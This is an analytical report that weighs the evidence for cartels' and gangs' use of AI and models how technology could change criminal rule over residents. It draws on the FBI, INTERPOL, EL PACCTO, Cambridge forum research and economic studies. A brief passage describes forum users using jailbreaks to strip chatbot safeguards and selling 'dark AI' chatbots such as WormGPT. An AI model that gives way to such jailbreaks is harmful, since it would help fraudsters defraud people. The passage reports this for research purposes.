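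### Cloned voices and timeshare calls

Voice cloning could bring the same kind of deception to the telephone. In a "distress" scam, a fraudster feeds a recording of someone's voice, perhaps from social media, into a model that can imitate it. A parent or grandparent gets a call in which a relative seems to be crying after an accident or arrest. In the extortion version, the caller claims to have kidnapped the relative and demands a ransom before the family has time to check.

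American victims claimed losses of more than $5 million to distress scams in 2025, according to the FBI. The FBI's report describes the scams as using voice cloning, but it is unclear whether investigators confirmed this in any given case. A frightened parent can mistake a sobbing stranger for their own child without any voice cloning, so proof would require a recording of the call or the software on the scammer's computer. The complaints are grade 2 evidence of losses, but the claim that AI produced the voice usually stays at grade 3.

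The FBI also received 1,764 extortion complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $2.9 million, or about 2% of both extortion complaints and extortion losses. These complaints could involve any use of AI, so voice cloning may account for only a small part of them. In December 2025 the FBI warned that criminals were altering photos or other "proof-of-life" media to make fake kidnappings look real. None of these figures separates organised groups from individuals, and one person with a laptop could run either scheme.

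Cartel timeshare fraud has a much clearer link to organised crime, but no publicly documented link to AI. A timeshare gives its owner the use of a holiday property for part of each year. Callers posing as brokers tell Americans with timeshares in Mexico that they have found a buyer, then ask for taxes or fees in advance. Once the victim pays, another caller may pose as a lawyer or official who can recover the money for a further fee. The US Treasury has sanctioned people and companies that it accuses of running such schemes for the Jalisco cartel. US authorities put reported losses from timeshare fraud in Mexico between 2019 and 2023 at nearly $300 million.

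The FBI counts timeshare fraud in its real estate category, which had 12,368 complaints in 2025. Of these, 115 (fewer than 1%) mentioned AI, and some or all of those may have concerned rentals or other property. A synthetic voice could help a cartel that is short of fluent English speakers, but the scheme was already profitable with human callers before such voices were widely available.

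## How good is the evidence that cartels and gangs use AI?

Many accounts of Mexican organised crime now claim that the Jalisco cartel (CJNG) and the Sinaloa cartel use AI to extort people, recruit members and plan smuggling routes. *Use of Artificial Intelligence by High Risk Criminal Networks* (Aguilar Antonio, 2025) gives one of the fullest versions. It was written for EL PACCTO 2.0, an EU-funded programme that works with Latin American and Caribbean countries against organised crime. According to the study, CJNG has specialised technical units that run romance scams and automated extortion from secure servers, while the Sinaloa cartel's cells adopt deepfakes and automatic translation on their own. Both would go well beyond the copying and pasting from ChatGPT that workers in scam compounds described.

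### Tracing the cartel claims

Aguilar Antonio's study included a case only if it showed "proven or highly probable AI usage" and a clear link to an organised group. It drew on more than thirty documents and on interviews with officials from nine countries. But the chapter on the two cartels doesn't separate the proven examples from the highly probable ones, and none of its footnotes cites an interview.

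Three of that chapter's twelve footnotes cite articles by InSight Crime. Three more cite one article, published on the news site Infobae on 27 August 2024, whose title attributes its claims to InSight Crime, which had published its own article the day before. Half the footnotes therefore lead back to one organisation. The rest cite a second Infobae article, an entry in the AI Incident Database (a public catalogue of harms involving AI), a blog post by the cryptocurrency-tracing company TRM Labs (twice), a study of criminal recruitment on TikTok and a 2021 UN report on terrorism. No footnote cites a court record, a seized device or a forensic examination.

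The table lists the main claims about cartels and similar groups, including some from other chapters of the study. All of them are grade 3 as claims about AI.

| Claim | Source cited | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| CJNG uses AI to conduct romance scams | Infobae, reporting InSight Crime | Second-hand |
| The cartels clone relatives' voices to fake kidnappings | AI Incident Database | The entry's own title says "reportedly" |
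| The cartels make deepfake videos of assaults and captures | InSight Crime | The study concedes that the volume is still limited |
| The cartels use software to plan routes around checkpoints | Infobae and InSight Crime | Could mean an ordinary navigation app |
| The cartels use software to pick out victims from personal data | Study of recruitment on TikTok | The cited study is about a different activity |
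| The cartels use face recognition to punish people selectively | None | Nothing to check |
| Colombian groups have "fully autonomous" cocaine vessels | El País | The headline calls the vessel remote-controlled |

The claim about face recognition matters most for criminal rule, because a cartel that could identify informers in street footage would have a new kind of power over residents. Aguilar Antonio cites no source for this claim, or for the claim in the same passage that the operators of KK Park, a scam compound in Myanmar, use AI to supervise enslaved workers.

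The claim about cocaine vessels confuses remote control with autonomy. The study calls them "fully autonomous" and, in the same sentence, "controlled by satellite".

Evidence of recruitment has a similar problem. The TikTok study counted more than 100 active accounts in Mexico, which supports the claim that criminal groups recruit on the platform but doesn't show that they used AI to do it. TikTok's recommendation system is a trained model and may well show recruitment videos to interested teenagers, but the cartels don't run that system.

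The study describes AI as helping the cartels to perfect their money laundering schemes, but it also reproduces a TRM Labs classification that puts automated laundering among the crimes where AI has great potential but little current use. The study's main example of laundering is the Sinaloa cartel's conversion of fentanyl profits into cryptocurrency through Chinese brokers, a process that doesn't require AI.

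A second report from the same programme followed a month later. *Weaponizing Artificial Intelligence* (Velasco, Flores Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) lists "use of autonomous drones by cartels" among the threats its cases illustrate, although specialists on Latin American drones have documented no confirmed attack in which AI chose or followed the target. The phrase may refer to drones that fly a preset route. Velasco and colleagues say they draw on recent work by EL PACCTO, Europol, INTERPOL and the UN, so their report isn't fully independent of the official literature that a reader might use to check it. A reader who finds the same claim on Infobae, in the incident database and in an EU-funded study could easily mistake what may be a single source for three.

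The claims could still be true. InSight Crime may have had good sources that it couldn't name, and voice cloning is cheap enough for any gang to try. Someone in a large cartel has very likely asked a chatbot to translate a message. But the footnotes offer little support for the much larger claim that there is a technical unit automating extortion.

### What Europol and INTERPOL report

Police agencies also describe criminal AI use in broad terms. Europol's *The blueprint of criminal opportunism*, published in June 2026, covers the most threatening criminal networks in the European Union. Its summary lists AI with digital platforms and encrypted communication as tools that networks use "to scale operations while minimising risk". It is unclear from the summary how much of the scaling depends on AI rather than the other tools. Aguilar Antonio cites the 2024 report in the same series to support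 a statement that traditional groups such as the Mexican cartels rely on outside technology brokers, but the series is about networks in the EU.

INTERPOL has published a more precise number, but its meaning is not entirely clear. On 3 August 2026 it announced that AI was "enabling 55 per cent of reported cybercrimes across Africa", while its headline said AI was "linked to" more than half of cybercrime there. ITWeb Africa's *AI transforms Africa’s cybercrime economy* (2026) describes the figure more specifically, as 55% of the cybercrimes that surveyed countries reported in 2025.

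A crime can be linked to AI without being enabled by it. If a fraudster in Abidjan asks a chatbot to correct the French in a fake loan offer, the crime is linked to AI, but a clumsier message might still have found victims. If the same fraudster uses a synthetic face to pass a bank's identity check, the crime may have been impossible without AI. A count that treats these cases alike measures how often AI was present, not how much crime it caused.

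INTERPOL's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026) draws on a survey of 49 African member countries, 36 of which replied. The response rate was 94% in West Africa but only 56% in East Africa. The respondents were police forces, national cybersecurity units and judicial authorities, and INTERPOL wanted "high-level insights" from them. INTERPOL didn't interview offenders or examine a random sample of cases.

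Those authorities would often struggle to tell whether a criminal had used AI. According to INTERPOL, many national units can't carry out timely forensic analysis or respond effectively to incidents involving AI-generated content. Its press release calls AI readiness in law enforcement "alarmingly low". If so, it is hard to see how investigators could have confirmed AI use in more than half of reported cases. They may have inferred it from fluent writing or realistic pictures, in which case they could have counted emails written by skilled people and missed clumsy ones written by chatbots.

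INTERPOL also writes that 72% of countries in the survey reported the presence of scam centres, but this total includes 14% that called them "slightly present" and 33% that called them "moderately present". Only 25% said they were very or extremely present.

INTERPOL checked the survey against data from security companies, including Fortinet and TrendAI. Such data can show that a malicious email arrived, but usually not how its author wrote it. In Africa in 2025, TrendAI recorded 600,000 detections of sextortion, in which criminals threaten to release intimate images unless the victim pays. INTERPOL discusses these detections under a heading about "AI-powered attack methods", but most of the campaigns came through Phorpiex, a network of infected computers that sends threatening emails in bulk. Sending bulk email takes only ordinary automation, and the sender can threaten to release a video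 that doesn't exist without making a deepfake.

Only about 2% of the FBI's complaints for the same year mentioned AI, so estimates depend heavily on who is asked. National authorities may suspect AI more readily than victims do. The gap is too large to treat either number as a measure of AI's share of cybercrime, and neither separates organised groups from people working alone.

### What criminals write on forums

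Researchers can also look at what criminals tell one another. Hughes and colleagues searched CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels, for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "prompt". They kept whole discussion threads that began after October 2022, the month before ChatGPT was released, which gave them 97,895 threads up to 10 December 2025.

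Software sorted the threads into topics, and two researchers analysed 3,203 of them in detail. They drew 300 at random across forums and dates, and another 300 across the topics. An LLM running on their own computers picked out the remaining 2,603 as relevant to "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program in plain language and a model writes it. One researcher also read more than 20,000 other discussions.

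The threads chosen by the LLM were longer and more interesting, but they made AI-assisted coding look far more common than it was. In the random samples, people mostly used AI for other things, such as producing content in bulk. Press reports and company case studies probably distort the picture in a similar way, because journalists and companies also choose the most striking examples.

Hughes and colleagues described two possible futures. In one, a single person could buy or run a "crime-gang-in-a-box" that did the work of a crew. In the other, which they call "vibercrime", offenders would use AI for basic coding and administration, while the business of cybercrime stayed much the same. They found elements of both, but little sign that software was replacing crews.

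Beginners gained the least. Forum users were fascinated by "dark AI" products such as WormGPT, which sellers advertised as chatbots without safety restrictions. They asked for free access and speculated about the future of hacking, but hardly anyone described using one successfully. People who said they had developed one of these tools eventually admitted that it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT and that anyone could get similar results with a well-known jailbreak, a trick for bypassing a model's safeguards. Jailbreaks for mainstream chatbots also became harder to find after late 2024, and usually worked for only a few days or a week.

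Beginners had little need for AI-written malware because they could already get ready-made scripts. Experienced programmers saved time on routine code but had to check the results. One user explained that without a basic understanding of programming, you wouldn't know which part had broken or how to ask the chatbot to fix it.

AI was more useful in schemes that already depended on volume. Forum users filled websites with generated articles to earn advertising money and ran social media bots. Some used generated pictures, cloned voices or automated replies in romance scams and to sell fake sexual conversations. These schemes still had limited success. Website operators were producing more pages partly because Google's AI summaries had reduced their traffic, and some romance scammers complained that lonely people were now talking to chatbots instead.

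The researchers later extended the data to 10 July 2026 and read another 575 threads. From January, forum users began to adopt Claude for coding on a large scale, as legitimate programmers had. They mainly used it to write ordinary software that a criminal business needs. Many announced that they had finished a project with AI, then complained that they couldn't make money from it. Some discussed AI agents, mostly for running bots and dull administrative work.

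This is grade 2 evidence. Its method is much clearer than that of the EL PACCTO study, but the forums are open to anyone, so the data miss invitation-only groups and criminals who talk only to people they know. The software that sorted threads by topic found no more than 100 in a month on any AI topic, which understates the amount of discussion. When the researchers tested it on six forum sections devoted to AI, it failed to assign 43.7% of the threads to any topic.

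The argument also relies on an absence of evidence. Hughes and colleagues reason that if AI had transformed hacking, someone would be selling the tools or writing guides, as happened with earlier innovations. This is plausible for a technique that is more profitable to sell than to use, but weaker for one that works best when few people know about it. A forum user the researchers quote makes the same objection, writing that the successful minority would never want to attract attention to their work.

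The study leaves out serious organised crime groups, so failure on the forums doesn't show that a much richer cartel would fail too. But that failure casts doubt on a common argument for the claims about cartels, which is that AI has become so easy to use that any criminal group must already have benefited from it.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

The forum data end in July 2026, about two months before several governments began to report more attacks. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted hacking, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open-weight models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones.

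Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of data breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October. That is about 52 a day, roughly eight times the rate in the spring, when there were fewer than 200 a month. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

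The Cambridge finding of "little disruption" covered the period up to July. Three agencies in different countries have since reported something more serious, so it is unsafe to assume that the Cambridge findings still held at the end of 2026. Hughes and colleagues' advice to governments and industry, which they summed up as "don't panic", looks less sound than it did in the summer.

But the reports don't show that the study was wrong about its own period, and some of their details agree with it. The NCSC said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent rather than new in kind, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. Hughes and colleagues had also found criminals using AI to do more of what they already did, and had seen an active trade in chatbot accounts. The reports differ most clearly from the study on hacking itself, where the study found hardly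 any use of agents.

Either the forum users changed their methods after July or other people carried out the attacks. The NCSC's description would fit professional gangs or hackers working for a state as well as forum members. Forum data from the autumn could help show which explanation is right. If the same communities were selling automated attack services by October, the study covered the period just before a major change.

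The three reports also differ in strength. Japan's figure counts reported breaches, only some of which involved AI. One break-in at a company that stores data for many others could produce dozens of breach reports. The British and American statements come from agencies that see many attacks but publish little of their evidence, so AI's role in those attacks remains a grade 3 claim. None of the three reports identifies a cartel or territorial gang as the attacker.

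### Reasons for exaggeration and for silence

Much of the evidence comes from people who benefit when criminals seem technologically advanced. Hughes and colleagues warn that security companies have clear incentives to present small experiments as a major phenomenon, and INTERPOL follows its assessment with recommendations for more technology and training. Criminals exaggerate too, because the sellers of dark AI wanted customers and a cartel gains if shopkeepers believe it can recognise any face or imitate any voice.

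Sceptics can also become attached to their conclusions. Hughes and colleagues openly criticise what they see as hype about AI risk, and readers should allow for that as they would for a company's sales interest. Their findings are easier to check than a company's, because other researchers can apply for access to the same data.

The evidence also misses some AI use. A chatbot that polishes an extortion letter leaves no mark on the letter. If a group runs an open-weight model on its own computer, no AI company has a record of it, and police who seize the computer may not know what to look for. Competent users are the least likely to be caught, so the known cases probably overrepresent clumsy users.

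These biases affect different claims, so they don't simply cancel out. Alarm tends to inflate accounts of impressive systems, such as automated extortion units and cartel face recognition. Concealment mostly hides dull uses, such as translation, drafting and document search. In late 2026, cartels and gangs most likely use everyday AI tools more than the record shows, and specialised ones less than headlines imply.

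New evidence could change both halves of that judgement. Prosecutors have used traffickers' phone messages as evidence against them for years, and those phones may now also hold chatbot conversations. A trial exhibit showing what a cartel member asked a model to do, and what the cartel did with the answer, would be stronger evidence than everything cited in the twelve footnotes.

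## By what mechanisms could AI strengthen or weaken criminal rule?

Whether AI strengthens a cartel's rule over residents depends on why the cartel governs them, so proof that it uses AI would not show that its rule is stronger. A gang that settles quarrels to collect fees needs different things from a camera than a gang that settles them to keep the police away from its drug corner.

### What groups gain by governing

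Governing takes time and people, and most criminal groups in Latin America don't appear to govern residents at all. The most obvious reason to do it is that a group that keeps order can charge for it. But Rio de Janeiro's drug gangs must have some other reason to govern. As Lessing points out, the Comando Vermelho and its rivals sell drugs and typically collect no taxes, whereas the city's militias typically tax residents and stay out of retail drug dealing.

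*Conceptualizing Criminal Governance* suggests several reasons for a gang to govern the area where it operates. Banning theft and brawls gives the police fewer reasons to visit, and a gang that settles disputes gives residents less reason to call them. Drug buyers are more willing to come to a street where nobody will rob them. Residents who feel well treated may hide gang members during a raid or make it harder for a rival to move in. Some leaders also enjoy the status, or feel a duty to the place where they grew up.

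Residents can inform on a gang, so a gang that relies on their silence has to keep them at least minimally satisfied. AI could help a gang collect more from residents, but it could also change how much the gang needs them.

### Sacks of coltan and grams of gold

*On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra, 2018) uses two mining booms in eastern Congo to study how armed groups decide what to tax. The groups included village militias, rebels with foreign links and army units running private rackets. Surveyors interviewed households and trained local people as "history specialists" to reconstruct the history of 239 villages and 411 linked mining sites for each year from 1995.

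Gold is easier for a miner to hide than coltan, an ore used in electronics. Coltan leaves the mine in sacks of up to 75 kilograms, while a gold miner typically produces no more than ten grams a day.

In 2000, processing firms rushed to buy coltan ahead of the launch of Sony's PlayStation 2, and its price rose from $90 to $590 per kilogram. Fighting over the mines increased sharply. Armed groups then settled at the coltan mines, offered protection and taxed the sacks on the road out. When the price of gold rose steeply after 2006, they couldn't do the same, so they settled in the villages where miners' families lived and spent their money, on average ten hours' walk from the mines. There they sold work permits, taxed the food markets and built administrations to collect what people owed.

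The coltan boom had the opposite effect on village administration. Groups in villages linked to coltan mines dismantled their tax offices and courts, apparently because they could make money more easily by taxing sacks of coltan.

A gang can't see a shop's takings without inspecting the books or watching the door, which makes them more like gold than coltan. Software that counted customers on camera or read stolen payment records would make them more visible. If armed groups elsewhere respond as they did in Congo, better surveillance could bring a gang more money while leading it to govern less.

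The study didn't test surveillance, and it took place where the central government had lost direct control of large areas. The booms also happened years apart, when different groups were active. The results for village administration were stronger when Sánchez de la Sierra compared each organisation only with itself, so a change in the mix of groups is an unlikely explanation. The data still depend on what people remembered, in some cases almost two decades later.

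### A model of an extortion fee

A simple model helps to separate what AI might change from what it would leave alone. Suppose a business pays a monthly fee *f* only if paying costs no more than the punishment it expects for refusing:

*f* ≤ *pL*

Here *p* is the chance that the gang detects and punishes a refusal, and *L* is the loss if it does. All the numbers below are illustrative. If the gang would do $2,000 of damage and punishes one refusal in ten, the highest fee it can enforce is $200. If cameras and better records raise *p* from 0.1 to 0.3, the limit rises to $600.

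But the fee is limited by what the business can pay. Suppose that the business would close if the fee went above $250, and that monitoring it costs the gang $50 a month at first and $80 with the new equipment.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of punishment (*p*) | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Highest enforceable fee | $200 | $600 |
| Fee the gang actually charges | $200 | $250 |
| Monitoring cost | $50 | $80 |
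| Net income | $150 | $170 |

The enforceable fee triples, but the gang gains only $20. If the new monitoring cost more than $100, the gang would lose money by buying it. The gang has also bought more monitoring than it needs, because a *p* of 0.125 is enough to enforce a $250 fee. A system that reached that *p* for $55 a month would leave the gang with $195.

The gang may also have more trouble punishing refusals than detecting them. When a collector leaves a shop without money, the gang already knows that the owner has refused. Suppose it notices nine refusals in ten but punishes only one in nine of those, which gives a *p* of 0.1. Perfect detection would raise *p* to 0.11 and the highest enforceable fee to $222. The gang would gain much more from punishing people cheaply, perhaps by drone. Cameras would be more useful for checking whether an owner who pleads poverty is lying, or for finding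 out who has been talking to the police.

The shopkeeper's decision depends on their own estimate of *p*. A rumour that the gang can read everyone's messages might raise that estimate at no cost, though the bluff would become less convincing if people refused to pay and nothing happened to them.

Actual fees can be far below the point at which a business would close. In *Gang rule*, Blattman, Duncan and colleagues (2024) surveyed nearly 7,000 residents and businesses in Medellín. Among businesses that paid a *vacuna*, the median payment was about $2 a week, or 3% of profits. About half of respondents expected threats or assaults if they refused to pay. The rest thought the gang would only stop protecting them, so for them *L* is the value of that protection.

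Medellín's gangs also have reasons to collect less than they could. Some leaders said they offered protection at a discount because keeping order helped their drug business. One gang member said some grocers escaped the fee because they were more likely to report the gang if charged. Victims may therefore call the police over a fee too small to bankrupt them, which would limit how much gangs can charge. Surveillance could raise that limit if it made calling the police seem too dangerous.

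### Charging each shop what it can pay

Information about victims can help a gang collect more money even if it doesn't make punishment any more likely. Suppose three shops can pay at most $100, $250 and $600 a month, and the gang can enforce any fee up to $600. If it must charge them all the same fee, it can collect $300 from all three at $100 each, $500 from two at $250 each, or $600 from the largest alone. If it knows what each can afford, it can collect $950.

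The extra $350 has to cover the cost of the information, and its size depends on how well the gang can enforce payment. With the original limit of $200, the best single fee would bring in $400 and tailored fees $500, a gain of only $100. A gang that is better at punishing refusal therefore has more reason to learn what its victims earn. Tailored fees might even keep the smallest shop open, while leaving all three owners with nothing to spare.

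Extortion records from El Salvador suggest how far real gangs were from this before AI tools were widely available. *Market Structure and Extortion* (Brown, Montero and colleagues, 2024) uses records of more than 50,000 extortion payments, averaging $8.10, that a wholesale distributor made between 2012 and 2019. When a gang stopped one of the distributor's delivery trucks, the driver phoned the company's security team, which confirmed the amount with the gang's representative and recorded it.

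Gangs charged slightly more for valuable deliveries. Payments rose by 0.04% for each 1% increase in a delivery's value, so a delivery worth twice as much cost the distributor only about 3% more. The value of the goods still in the truck made no clear difference. The company said gangs rarely looked inside the truck and instead judged a delivery by what they could see of the shop receiving it. Differences between places, routes and shops explained more than half the variation in payments, while the value of the delivery alone explained less than 1%.

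Software that estimated the value of each delivery might make gangs less money than it first appears. Gangs could have opened the trucks to check the goods, but chose not to. Inspections take time, and drivers who face long searches may stop coming. For a payment of $8, a rough guess based on the shopfront may have been good enough.

A truce between El Salvador's two main gangs gave them a chance to put more effort into extortion. In March 2016, MS-13 and Barrio 18 agreed to stop invading each other's territory, and the country's homicide rate fell by nearly half. Brown and colleagues compared municipalities where the gangs had been competing to those where one gang was already dominant. Payments rose by 20% to 25% more in the contested areas, though the gangs didn't collect more often. Arrests of gang members for making threats also increased. Weaker evidence suggests that payments rose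 most at shops receiving valuable deliveries, as one would expect if the gangs were tailoring their fees more carefully.

The distributor passed much of the increase on to its customers, and pharmacy prices for medicines rose by 8%. Businesses that can raise their prices can pay more before they close, so the ceiling in the model isn't fixed.

Brown and colleagues think the increase happened mainly because gang members had more time for extortion once they stopped fighting each other. AI could also free up time by keeping accounts or watching cameras. But the truce also made collecting money safer, which software wouldn't do.

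### When territory is worth less

Technology can also make territory less profitable. In US cities before the 1990s, drug buyers and sellers often had to find each other in the street. Few places were both public enough for customers and poorly supervised enough for dealers, and a gang that controlled one could decide who sold there. Mobile phones let buyers and sellers arrange to meet anywhere. *It's the Phone, Stupid* (Edlund and Machado, 2019) argues that this reduced street gangs' profits and, with them, the number of murders.

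The number of US mobile subscribers grew from 5 million in 1990 to 100 million in 2000. Local subscription figures were not available for most of the decade, so Edlund and Machado measured phone service by the number of tall antenna structures in each county and compared it with deaths from 1970 to 2009. In the 1990s, homicides fell more where companies built more antennas, especially in urban counties and among young Black and Hispanic men. The effect was larger for killings linked to gangs or drugs, and there was no effect on killings of wives by their husbands. By a rough calculation, phones account for 1,900 to 2,900 of the decade's fall of about 10,000 in annual homicides.

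Edlund explained in Columbia Magazine that drug dealing came to depend on private networks of customers, which more dealers could enter, so "it became less profitable and there was less to fight over". AI could extend this shift if chatbots took orders or drones delivered them.

The pattern across types of killing makes the explanation more plausible, but in the same decade aggressive policing also pushed dealers indoors, and phones made it easier to call the police. The study measured homicides rather than gang rule, so it can't show whether gangs that lost their corners stopped giving orders to the neighbours.

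Medellín is strong evidence that mobile phones don't always break up gangs' local drug monopolies. Its gangs began investing in street drug markets in the early 2000s, after phones had become common in the United States, and most still had a local monopoly when Blattman and colleagues studied them. Phones can also help a gang expand. Edlund and Machado cite Bertolai and Scorzafave, who proposed that mobile phones in Brazilian prisons helped one gang defeat its rivals there and then dominate drug dealing across a state.

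Online fraud makes local residents even less important to criminal groups. A street gang needs them as customers, fee payers or at least witnesses who stay silent, whereas a scam compound earns nothing from its neighbours and its victims may live on another continent. The syndicate running the compound still has to control its workers, but it would have few people left to govern if AI took over the workers' scripted conversations.

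Some Congolese groups made a similar change when they abandoned village administration for coltan. But a group could also spend its fraud profits on gunmen and keep its territory. It might even become more popular if it stopped charging fees and operated like Rio's drug gangs, which charge none.

Residents would not necessarily be safer if their neighbourhood stopped producing revenue. In *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, Henn, Mastaki Mugaruka and colleagues found that after a military operation stopped Congolese rebels from collecting taxes, the rebels plundered the same people they had previously preferred to tax. Unlike those rebels, a gang that moves into fraud has found a better income, so it may have less reason to plunder on its way out.

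### Losing the gunmen

Vanda Felbab-Brown argues in the Brookings commentary that automation will reduce crime bosses' "political capital" with the people around them because they will provide fewer jobs. Work as gunmen and lookouts has long supported people who couldn't find legal jobs. With drones, remote monitoring and automated weapons, someone in Chiapas, on Mexico's southern border, could kill a person in Sonora, on the northern border. She expects extensive layoffs among the tens of thousands of people whom Mexican groups employ, and suggests that some of those laid off may become roving bandits.

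This is a grade 4 claim, and how much support a gang would lose depends on which jobs disappear. A typical Medellín gang has 15 to 40 salaried members, so about 350 gangs provide roughly 5,000 to 14,000 jobs. Blattman and colleagues estimate that fees and protection services occupy only 10% to 20% of a gang's staff, or three to six people in a gang of 30. Most of the others work in the drug business, some as lookouts for police. Software that managed fees would therefore put few people out of work, but automating drug sales and lookouts could affect most of the gang.

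It is also uncertain how much support depends on jobs or local ties. In eastern Congo, fewer than one in five members of the army rackets shared the village chief's ethnicity, about the same proportion as in the foreign-linked groups. Yet households saw the army rackets as legitimate rulers in 69% of cases, compared with 17% for the foreign-linked groups.

Local support may also matter less to a boss who can watch and attack people from a distance. Felbab-Brown expects the same technology to make local populations easier to control. She interprets the Jalisco cartel's drone bombing of rural Michoacán as a way to drive out communities with close ties to its rivals instead of winning them over. Driving people out can clear a smuggling route, but it would destroy the income of a group that earns its money from local shops and drug buyers.

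A smaller workforce could make a boss safer by leaving the police fewer members to recruit as informants. But each remaining drone pilot or technician would know more and be harder to replace. They would also need somewhere to live and store explosives, and neighbours might notice.

### Why Medellín's gangs governed more when the state came closer

If gangs rule because the state is absent, more police and city officials should weaken them. Blattman, Lessing and colleagues tested this using a 1987 city bill that divided Medellín into 16 districts and required each to organise its own policing, dispute resolution and family services. Similar blocks on opposite sides of a new border came under different headquarters, some much closer than others. This difference in distance came to matter more over the following decades, as the city almost tripled its police officers per head and increased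 security spending nearly twentyfold.

The researchers used their 2019 survey to compare blocks across these borders. Residents rated the state 12% more accessible on blocks 400 metres closer to its offices. They also rated it 11% more responsive to disputes and disorder, but this was not statistically significant. Residents of the same blocks reported 23% more gang rule and rated the gang 17% more accessible.

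Gang leaders said in interviews that fights and robberies bring patrols, which scare away drug buyers and may lead to arrests or seizures. One leader said that the gang kept order "so the police do not have to come around". Disorder harms the gang more when the police are nearby, so the gang has more reason to prevent it. Some of the survey evidence fits this explanation, because the increase in gang rule was concentrated near profitable drug markets. In less profitable areas, gangs didn't seem to respond to the state.

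The survey didn't support the leaders' other claim, that governing well made residents loyal. In areas with profitable drug markets, residents on blocks closer to the state thought less of both the gang and the state. Governing might still have limited the damage that drug dealing did to the gang's reputation.

The comparison is convincing only if nothing else that affects gangs changed at the new borders. The researchers found that blocks on either side were otherwise similar. It is less clear that the result applies elsewhere. Medellín is wealthy for the region, and its senior police are mostly hostile to the gangs. Where a gang can pay senior commanders to stay away, it has less need to keep the streets quiet.

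*Statebuilding in the City*, by Blattman, Duncan and colleagues, evaluated a 20-month programme in which the city sent many more municipal staff, but not police, into 40 neighbourhoods. On average, the programme had a negligible effect on security and on how legitimate residents considered the state. Where the state had started out weaker, the effects ranged from none to negative.

A government that uses AI to increase police presence could therefore prompt gangs to govern more, at least where they have drug profits to protect. If phones or AI moved drug sales off the street, gangs would have less incentive to keep order. They might then remain but be worse for residents. Blattman and colleagues make a similar point about El Salvador, where gangs had almost no retail drug trade to protect and provided little order in return for the money they extorted.

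### Telling the mechanisms apart

Several of these mechanisms could operate at once, even in the same gang. Each would change fees, rules and staff differently, and researchers could look for these changes through surveys, company records and interviews.

| Mechanism | What would favour it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Better enforcement | Fees rise and refusals fall after a gang installs monitoring, but not in similar areas nearby | Fees don't move because shops already pay all they can |
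| Tailored fees | Payments follow each shop's income much more closely than in the Salvadoran data | Gangs obtain financial data but still charge by shopfront |
| Less valuable turf | Gangs stop guarding corners and enforcing rules as drug sales move online | Fees and rules continue after the sales have moved |
| Fraud without residents | Fees and dispute hearings decline as online income grows | Fraud profits pay for more gunmen and tighter local control |
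| Lost local support | More residents inform after a gang replaces lookouts with machines | Residents obey as before, or inform less |
| Gang response to the state | Gangs enforce more rules after police presence grows, mainly near profitable drug markets | Gang rule declines as police presence grows |

A rise in fees after a gang buys cameras would not by itself show that the cameras caused it. Payments in El Salvador rose by a fifth or more because of a truce, with no new technology involved. Researchers would therefore need to compare the area with similar ones where gangs had not bought cameras. A fall in tip-offs to the police is also hard to interpret, because residents may be satisfied with the gang or may believe it is listening.

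## Where has technology changed criminal rule in practice?

In several places, armed groups have changed how they treat the people around them after acquiring drones, internet networks or phone apps. These cases show which possible effects on criminal rule have begun to appear, though mostly without AI.

| Place | Who ruled before | What arrived | Main change for people there | AI documented? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
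| Rural Michoacán | A local alliance of cartels | Drones carrying bombs | Tens of thousands left | No |
| Three towns in Michoacán | Probably the same group as afterwards | Internet antennas | Forced subscriptions | No |
| Catatumbo | ELN and a FARC splinter group | Drones with bombs or loudspeakers | People afraid to go out, some ordered to leave | No |
| Rio de Janeiro and Ceará | Comando Vermelho and its rivals | Internet networks and a ride-hailing app | Less choice of provider, long outages | No |
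| Myanmar and Cambodia | Militias and well-connected landowners | Scam compounds with good connections | A captive workforce | Yes |

### Michoacán: driving people out

The Jalisco cartel (CJNG) bombed parts of rural Michoacán that were the home territory of Carteles Unidos, an alliance with close ties to local communities. A cartel that takes over such a place normally has to win residents over or frighten them into obeying, and some still help its enemies. CJNG avoided this problem by making the land unusable. Brookings compares its bombing to the scorched-earth campaigns that insurgents and armies use to separate a rival from its supporters.

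The bombing was not criminal governance in Lessing's sense, because an empty village has nobody to follow rules. CJNG took away its rival's base and gained control of land, but it gained no people it could tax or command. The bombing could still have been a first step towards ruling the area if CJNG later let residents return or brought in its own supporters.

Armed groups emptied villages long before they had drones, as paramilitaries did in Catatumbo in 1999 through massacres and land theft. Drones let attackers do this without sending gunmen down roads the defenders know better, which matters most when the defenders have local support. Drones probably made the campaign cheaper and safer for CJNG.

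The evidence that drones drove out tens of thousands of people is grade 3. It comes from one expert's account, which lists no villages or dates, and cartels in Michoacán also fight with guns and land mines. Someone who fled after a drone attack may already have been planning to leave because of gunmen. If drones did cause most of the displacement, they did so more through fear and damaged homes than through deaths, since the NCITE researchers found 77 deaths from cartel drones in all of Mexico over five years.

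Nothing in this account required AI.

### Michoacán: making residents pay for Wi-Fi

Another group in the same state wanted residents to stay and pay for internet service. In January 2024, Michoacán's prosecutors said a cartel had used stolen equipment to put up makeshift internet antennas in several towns, according to CBS News' *Mexico residents face deaths threats from cartel if they don't pay*. The group threatened to kill residents who didn't subscribe. Mexico News Daily places the scheme in two towns in the municipality of Apatzingán and one in Buenavista, and reports one arrest. Prosecutors reported no killings connected with the scheme.

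About 5,000 people paid 400 to 500 pesos ($25 to $30) a month, according to an Associated Press story carried by Newsday. That comes to $125,000 to $150,000 a month before the cost of running the network, so the story's estimate of about $150,000 is at the top of the range.

Local media identified the group as Los Viagras. Prosecutors wouldn't name a culprit during the investigation but confirmed that Los Viagras dominated the towns. If the media were right, a group that already ruled the towns used the antennas to charge for something new.

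The scheme is close to Lessing's boundary between extortion and governance. It resembles extortion because residents were threatened and then paid monthly, but it also imposed a rule on their behaviour by making them buy a particular service from a particular seller. Rio's militias impose the same kind of rule when they force people to buy their cooking gas.

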